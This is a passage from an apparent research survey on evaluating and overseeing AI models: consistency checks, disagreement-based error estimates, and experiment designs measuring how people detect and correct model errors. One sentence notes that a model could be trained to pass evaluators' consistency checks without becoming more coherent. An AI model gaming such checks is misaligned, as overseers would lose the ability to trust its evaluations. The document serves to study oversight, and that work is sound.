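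Lee and colleagues also found that models closer to people had better reliability scores, and they suggest using a model's distance from people as a stand-in for reliability. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's reliability score improves when it abstains on the same inputs as people.

### Checking whether answers fit together

People who can't evaluate a chess position can still recognise when two evaluations contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a test. They look for a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers, then check whether the model's answers satisfy Q:

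P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, and f(x) is the model's answer to x. If P holds and Q doesn't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

The chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. It evaluates a position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the game. Here P is "the second position is the first one turned by 90 degrees", and Q is "the two evaluations are equal". If Leela gives 0.7 and 0.1, it has misjudged at least one of the positions, though a beginner can't tell which.

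The table shows how often the engine's evaluations differed in four such checks.

| What changes between the two positions | Positions tested | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | Below 0.01% |

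Large contradictions were rare, appearing in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09 per cent). In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent, then at zero after the move it had recommended. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

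Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One pair of questions asked whether women will make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035, and whether they will make up half or less. The two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. If a model answers 30 and 45 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to wait until 2035 to find out. Other checks reworded a question, asked for sporting records in successive years, or tested whether related probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule:

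P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

Both sides give the probability that A and B happen together. The researchers scored every contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
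| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high rates for Bayes' rule partly reflect the scoring. Fluri and colleagues score that check by taking the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a gap of four percentage points reaches 0.2, while a question and its opposite need a gap of 20 points to reach the same score. GPT-4 did improve much less on Bayes' rule than on opposites, but because the scoring differs, the results don't show that the models were five times worse at it. In the rewording test, randomness alone explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions.

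These models are old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting result is that making a model more consistent on one check can make it less consistent on others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, strong contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but they rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on reworded questions and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent on Bayes' rule. A developer could therefore train a model to pass the checks that evaluators use without making its forecasts more coherent in general.

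A model can pass every consistency check and still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 50 per cent will pass checks based on opposites, reworded questions and Bayes' rule, but its forecasts are useless. A well-informed forecaster who occasionally gives 80 per cent to an event and 25 per cent to its opposite would rank lower on consistency.

The method suits decisions whose correctness people dispute. Lawyers who disagree about whether a suspect deserves bail can still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help the suspect's case. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing their criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

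A contradiction lets an overseer detect an error, which justifies stopping the process or asking an expert, but it doesn't show which answer to change. The overseer also has to check that the inputs are related in the intended way, because a reworded question may have a slightly different meaning.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Instead of comparing a model with itself, evaluators can compare it with another model. Suppose two models have the same error rate ε. Let w be the share of inputs that both get wrong, and a the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer. Each model is the only one wrong on ε − w of the inputs, and they give different wrong answers on w(1 − a). Their rate of disagreement is therefore

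d = 2(ε − w) + w(1 − a) = 2ε − w(1 + a)

If the two models never fail on the same input, their disagreement rate d is twice the error rate, and if they always give the same wrong answers, d is zero. In some experiments d nearly equals the error rate, though there is no obvious reason why it should.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting values, orders of training examples or training data. They measured how often the two networks disagreed on new photographs, which required no labels. When the networks were trained on separate sets of small photographs, the average error rate was 33.6 per cent and the disagreement rate was 34.8 per cent. When they saw the same photographs in different orders, the rates were 33.5 and 30.2 per cent.

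They prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Suppose many networks classify a set of pictures as dogs or cats, and for each picture 80 per cent of them say "dog". Two networks chosen at random will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. If the networks are calibrated, 80 per cent of these pictures show dogs. A random network will then be wrong on 20 per cent of the dogs and 80 per cent of the cats, for an error rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32 per cent. If only half of the pictures show dogs, the networks are not calibrated, and the error rate is 50 per cent while the disagreement rate is still 32 per cent.

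Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this argument is circular for unfamiliar data. Evaluators need labels to know whether the networks are calibrated on the new inputs, and with labels they could measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement grew, and worse still on data from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels. In their own tests with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the estimate often worked after a change of style, but it failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

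Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, offer a method that doesn't require disagreement to equal error. Earlier research had found that for many data sets, networks' accuracy on familiar inputs and their accuracy on unfamiliar ones fall on a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks often falls on nearly the same line. Evaluators can measure agreement without labels, fit the line, and use it to convert a network's known accuracy on familiar inputs into an estimate for the new ones:

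Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + intercept

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, which brings the relation closer to a straight line. For one collection of satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 80 per cent accuracy on familiar images, this line gives an estimate of about 75 per cent accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives about 74 per cent.

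Where the pattern held, the average error of the estimates was at most two percentage points. It didn't hold for images of cancer tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras, where agreement was scattered instead of following a line. Evaluators can see this scatter without labels, which is the method's main advantage. But to make the estimates, they need many networks and labelled familiar data, and the match between the two lines appeared only for neural networks.

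Language models from different companies may share too many mistakes for disagreement to be a good estimate of their error rate. In the 2026 test on Colombian law, models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. With a = 0.87 in the formula for d, disagreement falls below the error rate once two models share more than about 53 per cent of their errors. If both are wrong on 20 per cent of questions and share 80 per cent of those errors, they disagree on about 10 per cent of questions, so an evaluator using disagreement would estimate about half the true error rate.

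### When every model answers "four"

Suppose ten models look at 100 pictures of five-legged dogs and all answer "four" every time. Because they never disagree, their estimated error rate is zero, although the actual rate is 100 per cent. The line from Baek and colleagues would also miss the error if the models agreed as much on these pictures as on ordinary ones, because it would predict the same accuracy on both. The line could still fit well if the models that agreed most on ordinary pictures also agreed most on the altered ones, so a good fit wouldn't rule out this error.

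Many consistency checks would miss the error too. Mirroring the picture or rewording the question shouldn't change the number of legs, and the models would answer "four" each time. Comparing the models' answers with those of hurried people could even reward a model for giving the familiar number.

A different consistency check would reveal the error without anyone counting the legs. If an editor adds one leg to a picture, the correct count must rise by one, so a model that answers "four" both before and after the edit must be wrong at least once. Evaluators who suspect that a model relies on familiar answers should include edits that change the correct answer, because a model that ignores the picture will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

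### What each method can rank

| Method | What evaluators need | What they can rank |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from human answers | Many people's answers to each input | Models by how closely their answers and doubts match people's |
| Consistency checks | Inputs with a known logical relation | Models by how often they contradict themselves on the same checks |
| Disagreement between training runs | Two or more runs of each kind of network, and unlabelled inputs | Kinds of network by estimated error rate, if they are calibrated |
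| Agreement-on-the-line | Many networks, labelled familiar inputs and unlabelled new ones | Networks by accuracy on familiar inputs, with an estimate of how far it falls on new ones |

Because a rising straight line keeps the networks in the same order, the last method can't reveal when the best network on familiar inputs is no longer the best on new ones. Fluri and colleagues used consistency checks to find contradictions in Stockfish, another leading chess engine. But technical differences between the two engines prevent a direct comparison of how large their contradictions are, so the sizes don't show which engine is more consistent.

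Accuracy and behaviour can rank models in opposite orders when one model can use information that people can't. If the 100 blurred photographs show 60 dogs and 40 cats, the 60/40 model is right on 60, because it always ranks "dog" first. Another model detects traces of fur texture that people can't see, answers with certainty and is right on 90. Its distance from the human answers is at least 0.4 on every picture, while the 60/40 model's distance is 0. An evaluator without labels would see only those distances and might choose the 60/40 model, which makes four times as many errors.

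The less accurate model could still be easier to oversee, because people can use its stated doubt to see which photographs need other evidence. The more accurate model's ten errors come with no such warning, and people who can't see the fur texture can't identify them.

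## Designing a test of detection and correction

Comparing people's answers with a model's, picture by picture, shows which of the model's errors a person could correct. To learn what people do when they see the model's answer, researchers have to run an experiment that shows them the answer and lets them change it.

### People alone, the model alone, and both together

The experiment must measure the accuracy of people working alone, of the model alone, and of people who see the model's output, each on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This table uses invented figures for a test in which people count the legs of animals in pictures, and the unfamiliar pictures show animals with an extra leg.

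| | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 90% | 90% |
| Model alone | 98% | 10% |
| People who see the model's output | 97% | 60% |

A study that left out the first row would report that oversight raised accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures from 10 to 60 per cent. The first row shows that people would have scored 90 per cent without seeing the model's answers. On the familiar pictures, seeing those answers raises people's accuracy by seven points, so telling overseers to ignore the model would lower accuracy there.

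Familiar and unfamiliar pictures need separate scores. If nine pictures in ten are familiar, people alone score 90 per cent overall, the model scores 89.2, and people who see its output score 93.3. This is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. Yet the pair is less accurate than the model alone on familiar pictures, and less accurate than people alone on unfamiliar ones. Leaving the familiar pictures to the model and the unfamiliar ones to people would give 97.2 per cent overall.

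The test also needs some unfamiliar pictures that the model gets right and some familiar ones that it gets wrong. If the model were wrong on every unfamiliar picture and right on every familiar one, an overseer could get a perfect score by objecting to every unfamiliar picture, without counting any legs.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, took the same precaution with a different cue. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose cases so that the final advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether the two sources agreed or conflicted. If people followed the advice more when they could see the sources agree, they were responding to the agreement itself, because it did not predict accuracy.

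### Answering before or after seeing the model's output

In a sequential design, people answer alone, see the model's output, and then give a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue for this order because the first answer shows what the person would have done without the model. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, in which people see the output along with the task. At least two studies therefore used both.

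In the sequential design, though, people may improve just because they see the task a second time. The experts in *EduPanel* scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, first without the AI's scores and then with them, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The paper acknowledges that some of this gain could come from practice, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI. Adding such a group would measure the effect of practice.

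Asking people to answer before they see the model's answer also changes the task, because it gives them an answer of their own to defend. Reviewers at work often see the model's answer first. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that a recommendation can change how much evidence people want before they decide, even when their overall performance looks the same. A sequential test may therefore overstate how well people resist a model's wrong answers in a workplace where the model answers first.

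Researchers can run both orders and compare the results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw a statistical prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it.

Researchers have no unaided answers from the concurrent group, but they can estimate the model's influence by comparing that group with people who worked alone. In the first section's invented example, people working alone were right on 95 of the model's 100 errors, while comparable people who saw its answers were right on 50. Seeing the output therefore led people to get at least 45 cases wrong that they would have gotten right alone. The number could be higher, because the output may also have helped some people who would have been wrong alone.

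### Hits, false alarms and the overseer's threshold

Two rates measure detection, where the signal is always an error by the model. The hit rate, H, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer flags.

Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of caution. It assumes that every output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, and that this impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, though the two sets overlap. The overseer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width,

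d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, written Φ⁻¹ earlier, converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it is zero for someone who flags right and wrong outputs equally often. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive when the overseer needs strong evidence to object and negative when a slight doubt is enough.

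*EduPanel* provides figures for a worked example. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the AI's own. They counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. The experts caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the 80 scores that were right, so

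z(0.44) = −0.15 and z(0.10) = −1.28

d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½ (−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity (d′) and a neutral threshold (c = 0), they would have caught about 71 per cent of the errors and objected to about 29 per cent of the right scores. Caution therefore accounts for much of their low hit rate of 44 per cent. An organisation might change that caution with an instruction, but raising d′ would take better evidence or more skill.

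The paper's other measure of detection fits these figures. A planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77 per cent of the time, close to the 79 per cent expected from two bell curves of equal width with a d′ of 1.13. The hit rate rose with the size of the error, from 29 per cent when the planted score was two points off to 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four. With the same false-alarm rate, d′ rises from about 0.7 to 1.4.

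These values describe the 12 experts as a group, and pooling can make people look less sensitive than they are. For example, if two overseers each have a d′ of 2, but one is very cautious (c = 1) and the other very suspicious (c = −1), their pooled d′ is about 1.3. Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging is better, provided that each has judged enough errors.

A high hit rate means little unless the test also measures how often overseers reject correct outputs. Another paper called *Beyond accuracy*, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, tested language models as overseers of an AI assistant's recommendations. The overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the planted errors however the assistant described its work. But as the description grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible overseer rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent.

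The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. With p as the share of outputs that are wrong, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c* = (1 / d′) × ln[(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

About a quarter of the scores in the *EduPanel* calculation were wrong. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, c* is about 1.0, so the experts objected a little more readily than someone following this rule would. If only 5 per cent of scores were wrong, c* would be about 2.6, and an expert who followed the rule would catch 2 per cent of the errors. At that error rate, c* would fall to zero only if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer who rarely objects may be responding sensibly to a reliable model, so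 evaluators should tell participants how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Noticing an error and changing the answer

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task and separate it from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to change the outcome. A test of oversight has to record both whether people detect errors and whether they correct them.

The *EduPanel* experts objected to planted errors more than four times as often as to right scores, but they revised their own scores almost as often after right scores (17 per cent) as after planted errors (21 per cent). Objections and revisions evidently measure different things. Of the revisions made after planted errors, 17 per cent moved towards the planted score and away from the right one.

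Each expert already had their own score, so an expert whose score was right could reject the AI's score without revising anything. The low revision rate therefore doesn't mean that the experts failed to correct the errors they noticed. The correction rate would be the share of planted errors for which the expert's final score was right. Whether an objection without a revision does harm also depends on the workflow. It may be harmless if the expert's score is the one that counts, but it lets the error through if the AI's score is used unless someone overwrites it.

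A leg-counting test could ask two questions about each picture: "Is the model's answer right?" and "How many legs does this animal have?" The first question reminds people to check, so some participants should see only the second. Researchers can then measure how often people correct the model without a reminder.

### Who relied on whom

A corrective override occurs when the model's output is wrong and the person's final answer is right. Overreliance here means accepting a wrong output on a case the person would have got right alone. Both are behaviours. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance differs from trust, which is a state of mind. People can distrust a system and still follow it, for instance to save time.

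A sequential design with two possible answers has eight outcomes.

| First answer | Model's output | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Corrective override: the person kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrective override: the person found the answer late |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The error went through |
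| Wrong | Right | Right | The person adopted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | The model confirmed the person's answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person abandoned an answer that the model supported |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the four outcomes in which the first answer and the model's output differ, since agreement doesn't show whom the person relied on. From these four they derive two measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes as fractions:

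relative self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers given up for wrong advice)

relative AI reliance = good advice adopted / (good advice adopted + good advice refused)

Relative self-reliance measures how often a person keeps a right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a person's first answer is right on 60 of them. The person keeps 45 of those answers and gives up 15 through overreliance, so relative self-reliance is 45/60, or 75 per cent. On the other 40, the person makes the same error as the model at first but works out the right answer to 4 after another look. In total, the person corrects only 49 of the model's 100 errors and lets 51 through.

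The same data could also yield an overreliance rate of 51 per cent under a traditional definition that Raees and Papangelis describe. It includes every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person would have given that answer anyway. Ten of their 22 studies use this definition and another ten use the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, so two papers could report very different rates for people who behaved identically.

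For oversight, the corrective override rate matters most because it includes every error the person corrected. Relative self-reliance helps explain that rate. If people correct few errors but have high relative self-reliance, they mostly didn't know the answers, and encouraging them to override the model won't help much.

Schemmer and colleagues also explain why systematic errors make such measures worthwhile. If people cannot detect a pattern in a model's errors, their best policy is to always follow either their own judgment or the model's, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only if people can tell from the input or the output when the model is likely to be wrong.

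### How accurate is the pair?

Berger and colleagues give a formula that predicts the accuracy of a person who answers, sees advice and can switch. They use it to compare advice with a procedure in which the person and the model answer independently. Let p₁ be the person's accuracy alone and p₂ the model's. When the advice differs from the person's own answer, let A be the share of right advice that the person accepts and B the share of wrong advice. Then

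accuracy of the pair = p₁p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − B) + (1 − p₁)p₂A

The first term covers cases in which the person and the model are both right. The second covers cases in which the person is right and rejects the model's wrong advice. The third covers cases in which the person is wrong but accepts the model's correct advice.

Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so A is their hit rate and B is their false-alarm rate. If a model error is the signal instead, the hit rate is 1 − B and the false-alarm rate is 1 − A. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c means reluctance to take advice in their paper and reluctance to object here. Their d′ values still aren't comparable with those from *EduPanel*, because their rates cover only disagreements and *EduPanel*'s don't.

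As an illustration, take a person who is 70 per cent accurate and accepts 70 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice when it differs from their own answer. With a model that is 80 per cent accurate, the pair reaches

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 + 0.084 + 0.168 = 81.2%

This is slightly better than the model alone. Now suppose that unfamiliar inputs lower the model's accuracy to 50 per cent, while the person's accuracy and habits stay the same:

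0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.105 = 66.5%

The person would have done better alone, with 70 per cent accuracy. For someone with these habits, the advice helps only when the model is more than about 57 per cent accurate. In both cases the person corrects 42 per cent of the model's errors (0.7 × 0.6), so the correction rate can stay the same while the advice goes from improving the person's accuracy to reducing it.

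The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, which is doubtful when errors are systematic. If their errors overlap with a κ of 0.4, both are right on 63.6 per cent of inputs instead of 56 per cent. A person working with the 80 per cent accurate model then reaches only 78.9 per cent, below the model alone. The formula also assumes that people never change an answer the model agrees with, so it leaves out the late discoveries in the table of outcomes.

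### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers plant errors because a good model makes too few of its own for a test. *EduPanel* left 86 scores unaltered, and only 6 of them were more than one point from the reference score. Planting also lets researchers choose how common the errors are and be sure which outputs are wrong.

Researchers who plant errors also decide how noticeable those errors are. The *EduPanel* team changed 34 scores and later excluded 8 of them, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. The exclusions made the scoring fairer but probably removed some of the hardest errors. The experts also knew that the assistant could be wrong and were told to verify its scores. The 44 per cent may therefore be higher than experts would achieve in ordinary work.

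A planted error may also differ from the errors the model tends to make. A random leg count, for example, is easier to reject than the familiar "four". A test of systematic errors should therefore use answers the model actually gave. Researchers can record these answers in advance and show everyone the same ones, which keeps the errors natural and lets researchers control how many there are.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used errors that arose naturally in a trivia tournament. Teams of experienced players recorded their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then agreed on a final answer. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of people and AI systems, so errors were more frequent than they would be on ordinary questions.

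### How common the errors are

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often a target appeared in images that people labelled. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10 per cent of images contained one. When 90 per cent did, they raised false alarms on more than half of the images without a target.

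Overseers looking for a model's errors may well respond to rarity in the same way as people looking for targets in images. If half of the outputs are wrong in a test but only 1 per cent are wrong in use, the test will probably overestimate the hit rate. Researchers can give different groups different proportions of errors and measure how far the threshold for calling an output wrong moves. At a realistic 1 per cent, however, each participant would have to check 5,000 outputs to encounter 50 errors.

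### Feedback, expertise and time

If people learn after each answer whether the model was right, they may discover its pattern of errors during the test. Systematic errors are especially easy to learn, because an overseer who has had one mistake on a five-legged dog explained can expect the same mistake on a five-legged horse. The trivia teams saw how their AI systems performed as the tournament went on. When two systems disagreed, the teams' rate of choosing the right one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent. The rounds had different themes, so practice may not account for the whole increase.

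People who oversee AI models at work often get feedback late or never. A test of how they cope with a new error should therefore withhold feedback, and researchers should compare early trials with late ones in case people learn anyway. It is also worth testing, in a separate group, whether feedback teaches people to catch an error.

The number of errors people have already noticed may also affect how they respond to later outputs. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted in advance that people would use an AI tool less after seeing more errors, and that errors on easy tasks would discourage use more than errors on hard ones. Randomising the order of the outputs keeps such effects from concentrating on one kind of picture.

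Most studies in this field don't test the people who would check the AI's work in practice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often recruited online. But a professional title doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge. One of the *EduPanel* videos put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it without help. Researchers need to measure how accurately the kind of people who will do the checking judge the test items without help.

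Time limits matter too, as the leg-counting test with very short viewing times showed. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people short of time or mental capacity may accept an output without checking it. A test should allow about as much time as the job does, and people working alone should get as much time as those who see the model's output.

### Too few errors

An experiment can collect thousands of judgements and still test people on very few distinct errors. The 12 *EduPanel* experts made 312 judgements of planted errors, and if these were independent, the margin of error on the 44 per cent hit rate would be about 6 percentage points. But the 312 judgements concern only 26 errors. If every expert reacted to a given error in the same way, the margin would be about 19 points. The real margin lies somewhere between, so researchers have to account for the grouping. *EduPanel* does this by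 resampling whole videos, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues group their 4,551 judgements into 19 clusters, one for each task.

Results for individual overseers are even less certain. Someone who catches 4 of 10 errors has a hit rate of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 17 to 69. Someone who catches all 10 has an infinite d′, because z has no finite value at 100 per cent. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, and adjusts the false-alarm rate in the same way. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5 per cent, while 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5 per cent. Someone who catches all 100 therefore gets a higher d′ only because they judged more errors, so researchers should compare people only on equal numbers of trials.

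To show that people can correct a model's mistakes on five-legged animals, a study needs to include many different animals, just as it did to show that the mistakes are systematic. Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for having them all judge the same few errors.

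## What people do when the model is wrong

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on familiar and unfamiliar cases in three prediction tasks. They describe their experiment as the first attempt to include distribution shift in studies of how people make decisions with AI.

### Young defendants and short biographies

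Two of the tasks used records of defendants in the United States. In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether someone released before trial would break the terms of release by missing court or being arrested again. In the COMPAS task, named after its data set, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each record had seven attributes, including age, race and criminal history. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five that a classifier often confuses: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

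Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by keeping one group out of each model's training data. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 and over, the COMPAS model on those aged 26 and over, and the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters. The test then included younger defendants and shorter biographies.

The researchers chose these groups because the models did badly on them. Leaving out one gender instead made a difference of only about one percentage point in the pretrial task and three in the biography task, so they decided against it. They also drew five random samples of test cases and kept the one with the largest gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. The results therefore don't show how much leaving out a group usually lowers a model's accuracy. This matters less for a test of oversight, because people can only correct a model that makes errors.

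For each task, 1,296 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Of the six groups of 216, one worked without the model, two saw its predictions and explanations only during practice, and three also saw its predictions during the test. The cases came from a pool of 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar ones. The pretrial model was wrong on about 45 per cent of the young defendants, so the pool contained roughly 80 distinct errors on them, compared with the 26 planted errors in *EduPanel*.

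The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first two tasks and 20 per cent in the third.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone | People who saw the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 25 and over | 60.9 | 68.4 | Less accurate than the model |
| Pretrial release | Under 25 | 55.9 | 55.0 | About as accurate as the model |
| COMPAS | 26 and over | 60.0 | 65.5 | Less accurate than the model |
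| COMPAS | Under 26 | 54.5 | 56.1 | About as accurate as the model |
| Biographies | 281 characters or more | 63.5 | 84.1 | Less accurate than the model |
| Biographies | Under 281 characters | 68.4 | 76.6 | Less accurate than the model |

People who saw the predictions never did significantly better than the model alone, even on the unfamiliar cases. The gap between them and the model shrank on those cases, but in the first two tasks that was largely because the model got worse. People's unaided accuracy also fell by five or six points on the young defendants, so part of the model's drop may have come from the cases being harder, rather than unfamiliar.

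The result for young defendants is disappointing, because people and the model were almost equally accurate there. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) suggested that a person and a model are most likely to do better together than either does alone when their accuracies are similar, and they found such gains on product reviews and law school admission questions. The formula for the pair's accuracy shows that the person must also be able to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones when the two disagree. With accuracies of 55.9 and 55.0 per cent and unrelated errors, a person who could always do this would be right on 80 per cent of the young defendants. A person who accepted right and wrong predictions equally often in these disagreements would stay between 55.0 and 55.9 per cent. To reach 60 per cent, the person would have to accept right predictions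 about 18 points more often than wrong ones.

### Did people notice that the model was out of its depth?

In the pretrial and COMPAS tasks, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less often with its wrong predictions than with its correct ones, in all six groups for the pretrial task and in three for COMPAS. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognise when the model is more likely to be wrong.

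The drop in agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that people noticed the model's errors, because it also appeared among people who never saw a prediction. They agreed with the model only when their separate answers happened to match, which happens less often when both are less accurate. In the pretrial task, if people's errors were unrelated to the model's, the lower accuracies alone would reduce agreement from 54 to 51 per cent. With only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction is right, so the group without the model was right on a larger share of the model's errors among young defendants than among older ones. This higher unaided correction share gives overseers more to contribute, but it doesn't show that they noticed anything about the model. For COMPAS, two of the three groups in which the drop was significant didn't see predictions during the test.

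A related finding has the same problem. Several groups agreed significantly more often with right predictions than with wrong ones on young defendants, but mostly did not on older defendants. However, someone who agrees equally often with both can't be more accurate than a model that does better than guessing. In the pretrial task, people working alone were slightly more accurate than the model on young defendants, so they had to agree more often with its right predictions, whether or not they could spot a mistake.

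Comparing people who saw the model's predictions with people who didn't is more informative. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, when the model was wrong, most groups that saw its predictions gave the same wrong answer more often than the groups that didn't, so seeing the prediction made them less likely to be right.

In the pretrial and COMPAS tasks, seeing the model's predictions didn't significantly change people's overall accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 55 of 100 young defendants. A person working alone is right on 31 of those 55 and on 25 of the other 45, or 56 in total. After seeing the predictions, the person switches to the model's answer in about a fifth of the disagreements. This gains five right answers where the model is right and loses five where it is wrong. The total is still 56, but the person now corrects 20 of the model's 45 errors instead of 25. An evaluator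 who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the predictions had no effect.

People behaved differently with the biographies. They agreed with the model slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar ones, although it was less accurate there. They accepted more of its right answers but not more of its wrong ones, except in the group that never saw its predictions, where any agreement was a coincidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives people the confidence to overrule a correct prediction. In some groups, people agreed with right predictions 30 to 40 percentage points more often than with wrong ones on short biographies, compared with about 20 points on long ones, so they were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones on the unfamiliar texts. They may not have corrected every error they rejected, since someone who rejects "surgeon" still has four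 professions to choose from.

The tasks may differ because of what people can check. A biography usually contains words that answer the question. Participants in a pilot study said the biographies were sufficient, but complained that the defendants' records left out crucial information.

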